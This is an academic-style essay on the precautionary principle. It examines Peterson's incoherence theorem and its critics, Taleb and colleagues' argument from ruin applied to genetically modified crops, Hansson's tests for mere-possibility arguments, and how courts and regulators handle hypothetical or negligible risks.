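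The results also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. Steel calls the possible effects of climate change catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severe harm, but denies that a carbon tax costing 1 to 3.5 percent of world output by 2050 would be an economic catastrophe. Manson objects in a review that Steel gives no way of comparing a health catastrophe with an economic one. A grower facing bankruptcy might dispute the word "slightly" in the table, and the test provides no way to settle that dispute.

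### Peterson's theorem

Martin Peterson, who had co-written a defence of the principle in 2002, published a proof in 2006 that it conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, explains the result for non-specialists. In plain words, the theorem says that nobody can consistently accept all four of these conditions:

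- **Precaution:** if two options could lead to equally bad catastrophes, and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, prefer the other. Negligible chances do not count.
- **Archimedes:** if a good outcome becomes less likely and a merely acceptable one more likely, some reduction in the chance of catastrophe would exactly make up for it.
- **Dominance:** do not prefer one option to another that turns out at least as well whatever happens.
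- **Total order:** one can rank any two options, and if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

The conflict arises mainly between the first two. Peterson's proof uses only rankings of likelihood, but percentages make it easier to follow. Suppose two pesticides have these chances:

| | Excellent harvest | Ordinary harvest | Mass poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide A | 50% | 40% | 10% |
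| Pesticide B | 25% | 70% | 5% |

B has a lower chance of an excellent harvest. Under the Archimedes condition, some reduction in the chance of poisoning would exactly compensate for that. If the drop from 10 to 5 percent does so, A and B are equally good. But poisoning is twice as likely with A, so B is strictly better under Precaution. B cannot be both better than A and exactly as good. Peterson concludes that Precaution must be rejected, because the other three conditions are more fundamental.

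### Three attacks on the premises

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepts the theorem's logic but rejects its premises. The first objection is that the theorem compares outcomes, so it applies only when someone can list them. Many defenders consider the principle most important when nobody can, as with chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer.

Boyer-Kassem's second objection is that the Archimedes condition assumes ordinary benefits can always make up for an outcome, however bad it is. Defenders of precaution deny this, so they do not contradict themselves by violating the condition.

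The third objection is that Peterson's version of Precaution compares options only by their most likely fatal outcome. Boyer-Kassem imagines two ways to repair a leaking nuclear plant. The first method kills the repair team in one situation, which has a probability of 10 percent. The second kills them in eight other situations, each with a probability of 4 percent, for a total risk of 32 percent. Peterson's condition compares 10 percent with 4 percent and so selects the second method, even though it is more dangerous. If the eight situations are described as a single situation, the condition selects the first method.

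Peterson (2017) maintains the original conclusion in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, replying that the theorem assumes nothing about what the decision-maker knows, only that one could in principle rank the outcomes. In *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) largely gives up the first objection but keeps the other two, and reads the theorem as showing where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis.

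That reading is convincing, but the departure has a serious drawback. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves that the conflict remains without Dominance or Total order, even when some outcomes cannot be compared. The conflict arises if there is even one pair of options with the same possible outcomes where one is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe but is still an acceptable choice. To avoid the contradiction, a defender must deny that any such pair exists, however large the benefits.

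Most defenders do not want to be so absolute. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, examines two ways of allowing some trade-offs, and finds a problem with each:

- *Ignore small differences in catastrophic risk.* Imagine eleven pesticides, each giving a slightly better harvest than the one before and adding 0.1 percentage points to the chance of disaster. If only a difference of a full point counts, each pesticide is better than its predecessor, yet the first is better than the last. The rankings go round in a circle.
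- *Ignore catastrophic risks below a threshold.* Suppose the threshold is 1 in 1,000, and ten pesticides each carry a separate risk of 1 in 5,000. Each passes on its own, but together they carry a risk of about 1 in 500. To avoid this, a regulator would have to assess every product at once, which is impossible in practice.

Stefánsson leaves open whether to give up the principle or the conditions it violates. The results apply only to rules for choosing between policies, so they do not count against Steel's meta principle.

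### Trivial, absurd or redundant

Critics often combine these objections into a dilemma, arguing that weak versions of the principle are trivial and strong ones absurd. Sunstein (2008) writes in *Precautions & nature* that a strong version "condemns the very steps that it requires".

Sunstein's earlier article contains evidence against the first half of the dilemma. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until scientists were sure it was a problem. A principle that so many people reject is not trivial, although it may give little guidance. Sunstein also lists a version between the two extremes, which would require companies to use the best available technology to control an uncertain but substantial hazard unless they can show that there is no appreciable risk. This rule has definite consequences and does not usually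 forbid the steps it requires.

Narrowing the principle does not always help. Gardiner's restricted maximin rule avoids absurdity, but Steel thinks the cases it covers are so easy that critics can call it trivial. Peterson complains that advocates seldom commit themselves to a precise wording, and that a principle has no content until it tells people what to do in each case. Randall answers that a principle states an obligation, and legislators then write the rules that tell people how to carry it out, such as the requirement to test a pesticide before selling it.

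Greg Bognar argues that even a precise principle may be redundant, because assuming equal probabilities gives the same verdicts as Gardiner's rule. Suppose approving the seed coating would bring a gain of 50 if it is harmless and a loss of 80 if the bees disappear, while a ban brings 0. The average for approval is (50 − 80)/2 = −15, so the regulator should ban the coating. This method also works when the conditions for Gardiner's rule are not met.

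However, the result of assigning equal probabilities depends on how the regulator counts the outcomes. Suppose the regulator distinguishes three harmless cases: the bees avoid the pollen, they tolerate the chemical, or it breaks down before they feed. There are now four outcomes, and the average becomes (50 + 50 + 50 − 80)/4, or 17.5, so the regulator should approve the coating, even though the facts about it are the same in both calculations. Assigning equal probabilities is an example of what Hansson calls the tuxedo fallacy, which is treating unknown odds as known.

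Expected-utility theory can accommodate caution without this device. Most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980, although the average loss from the gamble is only $19.80. An economist can represent that preference by giving large losses extra weight. But the theory does not oblige a government to be cautious, a point made in the encyclopedia's rejoinder. Bognar's charge therefore has some force against the principle as a theory of rational choice, but much less against it as a legal duty.

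### Learning from error

Critics also object that people discover many dangers only by using a product. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer by trying things, noticing what goes wrong and correcting it. A rule that forbids trials without a guarantee of safety prevents the mistakes people would have learned from. It also blocks new products that would have replaced more dangerous old ones.

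Suppose a pesticide causes a severe allergic reaction in one user in 10,000. A trial with 300 volunteers has a 97 percent chance of finding no cases. A million users would include about a hundred cases, enough for doctors to notice a pattern. Requiring a longer safety dossier before approval would not help much unless the company tested many thousands of people, which is close to putting the product on the market.

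Indur Goklany, another critic, applies the principle to both sides of a decision and ranks the threats, so that danger to human life outweighs danger to other species and immediate harm outweighs later harm. He concludes that banning genetically modified crops would harm the poorest people. In 2004 the philosopher Max More proposed a rival rule, the "proactionary principle". It protects the freedom to innovate and requires those who want a restriction to prove their case and count the benefits the restriction would prevent. This reverses the burden of proof in the Wingspread rule and has the opposite weakness, since users may be exposed for years before anyone can prove the harm.

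A drug trial in London in March 2006 shows both the value of learning from error and the harm it can do. Six healthy volunteers became critically ill after receiving TGN1412, an experimental antibody, because of a biological effect that the British regulator called unprecedented. Peterson argues that such trials must continue because there is no other way to learn whether a drug is safe. But the staff had given the antibody to all six volunteers at almost the same time. If they had taken the precaution of waiting to see how the first one reacted, they could still have run the trial and learned the same thing with one casualty instead of six.

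Trial and error works best when mistakes show up quickly, can be traced to their cause and leave time for correction. An allergic reaction to a pesticide may meet all three conditions, but the slow damage from asbestos and chlorofluorocarbons did not, and trial and error with chlorofluorocarbons put the only ozone layer at risk.

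## Precaution only where ruin is possible

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues defend trial and error for almost all actions, but not for those that could cause ruin, meaning a loss from which the whole system cannot recover. Human extinction is the clearest case. They argue that anyone proposing an action that might lead to ruin must first show with near-certainty that it is safe, whatever its benefits. For all other risks, they would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with precaution as one consideration among several. For example, there was a precautionary case against cigarettes long before the evidence was conclusive, but it did not have to override all other considerations.

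This position avoids much of Sunstein's objection that the principle forbids every option, because few actions could destroy a whole system. Taleb and his co-authors argue that growing genetically modified crops is one of them, but using a modest amount of nuclear power is not.

### How small chances of ruin add up

Suppose an action has a probability p of causing ruin each time someone takes it. The chance of surviving it once is 1 − p, and the chance of surviving it n times is (1 − p)^n, provided that the occasions are independent. The chance of ruin at some point is therefore

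1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in ten thousand, the results are:

| Exposures | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

Each exposure to a small risk of ruin looks reasonable on its own, but with repeated exposures the probability of ruin approaches certainty. Taleb and colleagues conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

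Ruin is an absorbing barrier, the mathematical term for a state that a process can enter but never leave. A gambler might stake everything on each round, with a 99 percent chance of gaining 10 percent and a 1 percent chance of losing it all. The average fortune grows by 8.9 percent a round, so a gambler who wanted to maximise expected gains would play for ever. Yet after 500 rounds the gambler has less than a 1 percent chance of having any money left, and the average is high only because the fortune in those rare cases is enormous.

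### Thin tails, fat tails and connected systems

Past experience is a good guide to risks with thin tails, where extreme values are very rare, but a poor guide to risks with fat tails. Body weight has thin tails, and no adult weighs as much as ten average ones. Wealth has fat tails, and one person can own more than the poorest two billion people together. On a bell curve, which has thin tails, a deviation of six standard deviations is over a million times rarer than one of three. In a fat-tailed distribution, a loss twice as large may be only four times rarer.

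The paper's formal test considers two independent losses, X₁ and X₂, from the same distribution. The tails are fat if

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X₁ > x) → 2

as x grows. In words, when the total is huge, it is almost always because one of the two losses was huge. A long quiet record may then be misleading, since the event that matters most may not have happened yet. The authors' example is the financial crash of 2008, which followed two decades of apparently stable data.

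Connections between the parts of a system can create fat tails. Suppose each of 100 farms has a 10 percent chance of losing its crop in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten farms lose their crops each year, and all 100 almost never fail in the same year. If every farm grows the same variety and one disease can destroy it, all 100 fail together about once in ten years. The average loss is the same, but only the second arrangement can cause a famine.

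Taleb and colleagues combine the two distinctions as follows:

| | Local harm | Harm that can spread through the system |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Safe | Safe, with calculated risks |
| Fat tails | Safe, with rigorous risk management | Precautionary principle |

In the last case they treat the loss from ruin as infinite, because they add up destruction over the time it lasts and ruin lasts for ever. An infinite loss L reduces the threshold C/L in the cost-loss rule to zero, so any chance of ruin justifies any finite expense. Doubt about the science then strengthens the case for caution, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely. They therefore argue that people who distrust climate models have more reason to want a precautionary climate policy.

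### Why crops and not reactors

A reactor accident can do great damage, but Taleb and colleagues consider that damage local and well studied, so a government can weigh the costs and benefits. They would apply the principle only if nuclear power grew large enough that the harm might become global. Taleb disclosed that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a US industry association, had paid for lectures on risk in 2011.

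Even small amounts of modified crops worry them, because plants reproduce and a crop can cross with its wild relatives, after which nobody can separate the two. An error could also reach almost everyone through food. In 2014 almost 90 percent of US maize and 94 percent of US soybeans were genetically modified, and manufacturers put maize syrup, oil and starch in many processed foods. Monoculture, growing one crop over large areas, increases the danger, as it did in the potato famine of the nineteenth century.

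Farmers have altered plants for thousands of years, but "The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" argues that genetic engineering differs from breeding, which proceeds by small changes that people test locally over generations. A harmful variety usually dies out before it has spread far. An engineer can put a fish gene into a tomato in a single step, and companies can distribute a modified crop widely before anyone notices slow harms. By this reasoning, extreme harm is more likely from genetic engineering, whose risks are fat-tailed, than from breeding, whose risks are thin-tailed.

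### Replies to the charge of paralysis

Critics often say that a truly cautious person could never cross the road. Taleb and colleagues answer that pedestrians look before they cross, and that one person's fatal mistake does not spread to everyone else and, if anything, makes others more careful. Other critics ask whether people should act as if the Loch Ness monster existed, since nobody has proved that it doesn't. Taleb and colleagues reply that even a real monster would threaten only Loch Ness. They also reject the suggestion that scratching one's nose might set off a chain of events that ends life on Earth, because the planet has survived trillions of small disturbances, which makes the risk practically zero.

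They also answer the objection that precautions may themselves be ruinous. They prefer to remove the source of a threat rather than add a new technology to counter it, because the new technology will have unforeseen effects of its own. They therefore reject using modified crops to prevent famine, comparing this to playing Russian roulette to get out of poverty. They blame hunger on bad economic and agricultural policy, noting that the United States was turning more than 40 percent of its maize into ethanol, enough by their estimate to feed two-thirds of a billion people.

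One of the co-authors, the philosopher Rupert Read, returns to the paralysis charge in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*. Read denies that societies must choose between modified crops and heavy pesticide use, and wants them to look for a third option safer than either. Read says people can ignore outlandish threats, such as a Giant Pumpkin taking revenge on the Earth, but concedes that no formula separates these from credible threats and leaves the distinction to judgement.

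These replies answer the road and monster objections, because the harms in those examples are local. The reply to the nose-scratching objection also requires a probability so low that it can be treated as zero, and someone has to decide which risks of ruin are that improbable.

### When both choices could end in ruin

A ban on modified crops might also lead to ruin. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a new fungus will attack the world's cereals and that only genetic engineering could produce a resistant variety in time. If ruin counts as infinite harm, the expected harm of the ban is infinite too. The calculation then cannot rank growing the crops against banning them, even if one is a thousand times more dangerous than the other, because a thousand times infinity is still infinity. Better food policy may well be the answer to most hunger today, but it does not reduce the chance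 of the fungus to zero, so the expected harm of the ban would still be infinite.

One repair is to choose whichever option has the lower probability of catastrophe and to consider other costs and benefits only to break a tie. Steel and the philosopher Bartha have defended a rule of this kind. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, grants that it may make sense for human extinction, which either happens or does not. But most disasters come in degrees. If a government defined catastrophe as a million famine deaths, it could weigh a crop's benefits against a risk of 999,999 deaths, but no benefit could justify the slightest chance of one more. Making the boundary vague avoids that jump, but then the rankings may again be circular, or the rule may forbid every option.

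The objection matters here because Taleb and colleagues sometimes apply the idea of ruin to the loss of "an irreplaceable aspect of a system", which could be much less serious than extinction. The repair also requires an estimate of which option is more likely to end in ruin, and their argument was supposed to make such estimates unnecessary.

Absolute priority is hard to accept even for preventing extinction. In *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), the neurologist Steven Novella says he would accept a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating a black hole that swallows the Earth if the experiment could give the world cheap, clean fusion power. Counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive, the expected loss is 0.008 of a life, and clean power would probably save far more. Counting future generations would make the loss enormously larger, but humanity's future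 is presumably finite, so some risks would still be small enough to accept. If extinction were valued as a loss of 10 million billion euros and a ban on modified crops cost 100 billion, the ban would be worthwhile if the probability of extinction were above 1 in 100,000. That rule is still very cautious, but applying it requires a judgement about whether the risk from modified crops exceeds that threshold.

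### Does the risk stay the same?

The formula for repeated exposures assumes that each exposure is independent and carries the same risk. Planting modified crops year after year may be different, because the main uncertainty may be whether they are dangerous at all. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the crops carry a 1 in 1,000 risk of ruin every year, and a 90 percent chance that they carry none. However long people grow them, the total chance of ruin never exceeds 10 percent. The total can also stay small if people learn to make the technology safer. If the annual risk starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves every year, it adds up to less than 1 in 5,000 over all future years.

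Neither calculation shows that modified crops are safe, and a 10 percent risk would be far too high. In the first, thirty years without disaster lowers the probability that the crops are dangerous only from 10 to about 9.7 percent, so Taleb and colleagues are right that a short record proves little about rare disasters. But they also rely on a record when they call natural variation safe because life has survived it for over three billion years. Learning how a new crop's genes behave and spread can change the probability much faster than waiting for a longer record.

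### The missing route from a crop to ruin

Biologists have mostly attacked the claim that modified crops could cause ruin. Parrott Lab, a crop-genetics group at the University of Georgia, reconstructs the disaster that the paper seems to imply, in which a modified gene makes a crop so attractive that farmers everywhere plant it, a new disease destroys it, and humanity starves. The group replies that no variety has ever grown well everywhere, because each needs many genes suited to local temperature, soil and day length, and that few if any plant diseases thrive everywhere either. It adds that if such a crop were possible, conventional breeders could produce it too.

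Novella considers invasive species much riskier than modified crops, but adds that even they devastate ecosystems without destroying them, because a new balance emerges. Many engineered traits would not spread far in the wild. Beard and Polfer (2017), of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, point out that bacteria engineered to make insulin divide more slowly than their wild relatives and lose out to them outside the laboratory. They worry more about traits such as resistance to pests or disease, because these can help the organism itself.

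Quillette's *Should We Be Worried About GMOs?* (2017) illustrates that danger with a sugarcane called Q124. It resisted the fungal disease orange rust so well that it eventually made up 85 percent of the cane in Central Queensland. In 2000 a new strain of the fungus overcame the resistance and caused the costliest disaster in the industry's history. Breeders had produced Q124 without genetic engineering, so a rule against modified crops would not have stopped it. The loss was also regional and fell well short of ruin.

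Tagliabue (2015), in *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole*, a letter to *Nature Biotechnology*, argues that "GMO" is not a coherent category. Two potatoes, Amflora and Super, lack the same type of starch. Engineers altered Amflora's genes directly, while breeders produced Super by mutagenesis, which uses radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations. Under the ruin argument, only Amflora would count as a threat to the world. Tagliabue also notes that monoculture exists without genetic engineering, as on Indonesia's oil palm plantations, and that seed companies cross an engineered trait into tens or hundreds of local varieties.

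The biologist Trevor Charles had already raised several of these points in a review, asking what mechanism could produce global harm and what counted as a GMO. In *Response to review by Trevor Charles*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) answer that financial panics, power cuts and epidemics have different mechanisms, but in all of them harm spreads through connected parts. They agree that monoculture is dangerous in itself and say that engineering makes it more so, because every ecosystem evolved without engineered organisms. They compare asking them for biological citations to asking a carpenter about the odds at roulette. They also insist that the principle does not require evidence of harm, which would come too late in a case of ruin.

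The statistician Andrew Gelman likes the carpenter comparison and agrees that risks which strike everyone at once deserve separate treatment, but he is sceptical of arguments from "the burden of proof" or "near-certainty". One weakness of the comparison is that the odds at roulette depend on whether the wheel is level, which a carpenter can check. Similarly, whether a modified maize plant can produce a harm that spreads is a question for biologists, because connections show only that such a harm could travel if it arose.

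The reply to Charles also contains evidence against a sharp line between engineering and breeding. It quotes a 2004 US National Academy of Sciences ranking of techniques by how likely they are to have unintended effects. Mutagenesis ranks as the most likely, while one method of engineering, using genes from a closely related species, ranks below some ordinary crossing. Taleb and colleagues object that the ranking concerns genetic effects rather than ecological ones, and that mutagenesis usually makes smaller changes. They add that three of the four riskiest techniques on the list are forms of engineering. On the project's web page, *The Precautionary Principle*, they have since narrowed their target to transgenic organisms, which carry transferred genes. That definition would still cover a plant whose transferred gene does nothing to help it spread.

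Beard and Polfer want regulators to ask what role any new organism, however people produced it, could come to play in the wider system. Taleb and his co-authors could accept that test without giving up their mathematics. In *Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle* they call genetic modification a "subplot" and say that critics can legitimately answer them by showing that a particular technology has thin tails or no systemic effects. Regulators applying the test would have had more questions about Q124 than about an engineered bacterium that cannot survive outside its tank.

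## When does a conceivable harm count as a reason?

A regulator who asks what a new technology might do to people or ecosystems will never run out of answers. Modified maize might cause an allergy that takes forty years to appear, and phone signals might disturb some process in the brain that nobody has discovered. No experiment can exclude every such story, and critics build a standard objection to the precautionary principle on this fact:

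1. For any technology, someone can describe a serious harm that it might cause and that nobody can rule out.
2. If a harm only has to be conceivable to justify precautions, there is a reason to forbid every technology.
3. Someone can also describe a serious harm that might follow from forbidding the technology.
4. There is therefore just as much reason to forbid the ban, and the principle gives no guidance.

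Sunstein's argument that there are risks on every side relies on side effects for which there is at least some evidence, such as arsenic in private wells. This objection requires only that a harm be conceivable, so research into side effects cannot answer it.

### Pascal's wager and the catastrophe principle

Neil Manson gave the objection its best-known form in a 2002 paper. As Turner and Hartzell explain, Manson targets a "catastrophe principle". Its harm condition is a catastrophe, and its knowledge condition is mere possibility, meaning that, for all anyone knows, the activity could lead to the catastrophe.

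This principle works like Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that people should believe in God as a precaution. If God punishes unbelievers for ever, an unbeliever loses everything, while a mistaken believer loses little. Even a slim possibility of eternal suffering therefore seems reason enough to believe. Critics answer that God might reward people who believe only what the evidence supports and punish those who believe as a precaution. That God is just as conceivable, so the wager supports unbelief as strongly as belief.

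Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle has the same form. Suppose someone wants to ban a new insecticide because it might, for all anyone knows, wipe out all insect life. Someone else can reply that the ban might spare a mosquito that later spreads a deadly virus around the world. Neither person has any evidence, and the two arguments cancel out. Treating the losses as infinite, as in the argument from ruin, does not break the tie. Allowing only remedies that could not lead to catastrophe does not help either, because no remedy would qualify.

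The argument defeats the catastrophe principle, but few defenders of precaution hold such an extreme view. It also depends on the two imagined catastrophes being equally well supported, and often they are not.

### Hansson's two tests

Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, proposes a way of comparing such possibilities without assigning them probabilities. The article concerns nanotechnology, where enthusiasts and opponents both appeal to devices that nobody has built. A *mere possibility argument*, in Hansson's terms, draws its conclusion only from the fact that an action might have some effect. It has two forms:

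- **Negative:** A can lead to B. B should not happen. So nobody should do A.
- **Positive:** A can lead to B. B should happen. So someone should do A.

One argument against nanotechnology is that it might make mind control possible, and one argument for it is that it might produce devices that clear blocked arteries. People on each side tend to notice the uncertainty only in the other side's prediction.

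Sometimes a speaker can cite a probability, which is a better reason than a mere possibility. A smoker who hears that cigarettes can kill might reply that newspapers say the same about eggs and milk. The speaker can then answer that smoking kills about half of smokers early. Nobody has such a figure for a technology that does not exist yet.

Mere possibility arguments can still be sound. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to their head and prepares to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns that it might be loaded. The visitor should put it down, even though there is no reason to think it is loaded. A similar argument opposes research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ, because they might prove toxic after many years. But the devices might also cure diseases better than existing drugs do, whereas the visitor gives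 up only a moment's amusement. The warning about the pistol also owes some of its force to common knowledge that loaded pistols can kill.

Hansson offers two tests for telling good arguments of this kind from bad ones. In the **test of alternative effects**, one looks for an opposite effect of the same action. The original argument fails if that effect is at least as plausible and important as the harm. For example, insect-sized flying robots might make military attacks easier, but they might also gather intelligence, and reliable intelligence on both sides might prevent wars. An opponent could answer that terrorists might use the robots, and a supporter that terrorists would find it harder to hide from them. Hansson leaves that dispute open. When the good and bad effects matter equally, the test removes the argument against the action but does not provide one for it.

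Under the **test of alternative causes**, a harm counts as a reason against an action only if it is more plausible with the action than without it. Critics say that nanotechnology might widen the gap between those who have access to it and those who do not. So might any useful technology, including whichever one would receive the money instead, so this is no reason to single out nanotechnology. The test also applies to hoped-for benefits. Nanotechnology might provide cheap desalination, but until someone can outline how, it is just as plausible that biotechnology would. Almost any action might also start a chain of conflicts that ends in war, so one can ignore that possibility unless it is more credible for one option than for the others.

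"No less plausible" includes cases where nobody can tell which possibility is more plausible. Searching for rival possibilities guards against considering only the dangers that someone happens to have mentioned, and against selecting those that suit an opinion one already holds. For arguments that survive both tests, Hansson mentions some signs that a possibility is serious, including novelty, effects without limits in space or time, and interference with a complex system in balance.

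### The tests applied to pesticides, food and phones

Suppose a company wants to sell an insecticide that breaks down very slowly, and a critic says that it may build up in food chains. Animals that cannot break it down retain much of the amount they eat, so predators can end up with far higher concentrations than their prey. If the concentration rose tenfold at each step from plankton to small fish, large fish and fish-eating birds, it would be a thousand times as high in the birds as in the plankton. An insecticide that decayed within days could not do this, so the argument passes the test of alternative causes. There is no equally plausible way for the build-up to protect the birds. Better harvests are another alternative effect. They could defeat the argument if no other insecticide worked, but not if a less persistent one would do. The harm has all three marks of seriousness. The claim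 can also be tested fairly soon, because a laboratory can measure how fast the substance decays and how readily it dissolves in fat.

The claim that genetically modified food may have unknown long-term effects is much weaker. A newly bred potato may have them too, as may a fruit that Europeans began to import twenty years ago, and some of these effects might be good. As it stands, the claim gives no reason to treat modified food differently from other new food. A critic of modified food could strengthen it with evidence of a specific difference, for instance that the transferred gene produces a protein resembling a known allergen, or with evidence that engineering causes surprises more often than breeding does, as Taleb and his co-authors tried to show.

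"Phone signals may harm people in an undiscovered way" has the same defect even more clearly, because an undiscovered mechanism can connect any cause with any harm. The same claim could be made about LED lamps or nylon shirts. Phones also have an obvious good effect, since people use them to call ambulances. The case does have some of Hansson's marks, because mass exposure is fairly new, reaches almost everyone and involves the brain, a complex system. But the argument has already failed, and the marks only show how serious a surviving argument is.

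However, the verdict depends on which options one compares. Being able to call an ambulance is a reason to keep using phones, but people can still make those calls while holding the phone farther from the head, which reduces the power the head absorbs. If the signals do any harm, absorbing less of them probably means less harm. The case for this small step resembles the warning about the pistol, because the user gives up almost nothing.

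The choice of comparison matters for food too. The unknown harms of a genetically modified potato look more plausible than those of a potato that people have eaten for centuries, but no more plausible than those of a newly bred one. The comparison with the long-eaten potato therefore supports caution about new food in general.

### Plausible and realistic threats

Other philosophers build a test of plausibility into the principle itself. David Resnik's version requires reasonable measures against threats that are "plausible and serious". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists some of the criteria Resnik uses to judge plausibility, including coherence, analogy, precedent, precision and simplicity. The insecticide does well on these, since chemists know of other persistent substances that dissolve in fat, whereas the claim about phones has no precision at all. Resnik distinguishes plausibility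 from probability, so a threat can be plausible even if we think it almost impossible that it will happen.

Much then depends on whether a threat counts as plausible. The encyclopedia cites an argument by Petrenko and McArthur that the probability of a very great harm becomes almost irrelevant once the harm is scientifically plausible. Simon Caney argues that if climate change could plausibly violate human rights, and another policy would avoid this without violating any, governments should treat the violation as certain. But if one threat is just above the line for plausibility and an equally terrible one is just below it, the first is treated almost as a certainty while the second is ignored. That is hard to justify when analogy, coherence and precision are all matters of degree.

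Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be "realistic" has the same purpose, but Gardiner does not define the word. Sandin (2004), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Concept of Precaution*, treats a similar requirement as part of what "precaution" means. People who take a precaution must have good reasons to believe that the harm is more than logically possible and that their action will help prevent it. Sandin imagines a factory worker who dances at the gates every morning to appease the evil spirits in a hazardous chemical. The worker is sincere and the chemical is dangerous, but the dance is not a precaution. But Sandin allows the standard for good reasons to depend on modern science or on a particular culture, so people in a culture that believed in the spirits could call the dance a precaution.

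### Hypothetical risk in court

The EU's Court of First Instance made a similar distinction in *Pfizer* (case T-13/99), decided in September 2002. Pfizer made virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to speed up growth. In 1998 the Council of the EU banned this use because bacteria in the animals might become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people. The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had seen no immediate risk.

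The court held that the authorities did not need conclusive evidence of the risk. But they could not take a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture" (quoted in *New Developments in the Case Law of the Court of First Instance*), and they first had to assess how probable and how serious the harm was. The court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP, 2002). Biologists already knew that bacteria exchange resistance genes, and the Council could cite an experiment in rats, so the danger was more than conjecture even though the experts disagreed about its size.

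By this standard, evidence that the insecticide persists and dissolves in fat might justify a ban, but the mere possibility that phones have some undiscovered effect could not. The judges did not specify how much evidence turns a conjecture into a risk. They also required an assessment of probability, although people invoke the precautionary principle mainly when they lack reliable probabilities.

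### Risks too small to consider

Regulators could instead ignore every risk below a certain probability, called a de minimis threshold after the legal maxim that courts do not concern themselves with trifles. Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, trace the idea to the US Food and Drug Administration, which argued in the 1980s that many substances can cause cancer in principle but are very unlikely to do so in the quantities people use. Carter and Peterson think it absurd to take precautions against a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 19 billion from certain food additives. Even if everyone now alive ate those additives, the expected number of cancers would be less than one.

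Small risks can add up, as Stefánsson's example of the ten pesticides showed. Carter and Peterson raise two further puzzles about how much evidence the precautionary principle should require. The first is whether the standard should depend on how bad the harm would be. It seems that it should, because acting against a reactor that might kill ten billion people should require less evidence than acting against one that might kill ten. But then someone has to decide how bad the harm is. An environmental regulator may see the extinction of an Alaskan salmon species as a severe loss, while a company that wants to build there does not. Carter and Peterson argue that averaging everyone's interests would not help, because entrenched interests would keep the average much the same however great the real damage was.

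Steglich-Petersen, in *The epistemology of the precautionary principle*, replies that every decision rule that counts costs and values requires someone to settle such conflicts, and that political institutions exist to do so. In a rejoinder with the same title as their first article, Carter and Peterson insist that the principle is hard to formulate, not just to apply. Steglich-Petersen has the stronger argument. The cost-loss rule, with its threshold of C/L, already requires less evidence as the loss grows, and people can state it exactly without agreeing on what a salmon species is worth.

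The other puzzle concerns estimates that may be wrong. Suppose experts put the chance that a substance causes cancer at one in a billion but are only 1 percent sure of that figure. Multiplying the two numbers gives one in 100 billion, so the less the experts trust their estimate, the safer the substance looks, which is absurd. One could instead multiply 1 percent by the probability that the substance is safe, which gives a probability of safety of just under 1 percent and makes doubt a reason for caution. Carter and Peterson consider this second calculation arbitrary unless someone can explain why it is right.

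Setting separate thresholds for the probability of harm and for experts' confidence in that estimate does not work either. Suppose a regulator ignores risks below one in a billion as long as experts are at least 95 percent sure of the estimate. The regulator would then ignore a risk just under one in a billion if the experts were 95 percent sure, but not a risk of one in a trillion if they were 94 percent sure.

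Steglich-Petersen defends calculating the probability of safety, because many versions of the precautionary principle require the proponent to show that an activity is safe. Carter and Peterson answer that the burden of proof determines who must supply information, not how to combine it. They are right about that, but there is a simpler solution. Both multiplications leave out what the risk would be if the estimate were wrong. If q stands for that risk, the overall risk is

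0.01 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.99 × q

If q is one in a thousand, the overall risk is also about one in a thousand. If q is one in a trillion, the overall risk is even smaller than the experts' estimate. In an example from Steglich-Petersen that fits this solution, someone in Baltimore reads that there is an 80 percent chance of thunderstorms, then realises the forecast may have been for Chicago. That doubt alone does not make a storm in Baltimore more or less likely than 80 percent.

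Doubt about an estimate is a reason for caution only if there are grounds for thinking that the true risk is higher than estimated. Carter and Peterson assume that there usually are, because most publicly debated risks are not negligible. A record of similar estimates that proved too low would be better evidence.

### Harms that nobody had named

A rule that dismisses every unspecified harm will sometimes dismiss a warning of a real disaster. A critic who warned in 1930 that the new chlorofluorocarbons might damage the atmosphere in some unknown way would have been correct. Yet the warning would have failed the test of alternative causes, offered no mechanism that Resnik could have judged plausible, and counted as conjecture under the *Pfizer* judgment.

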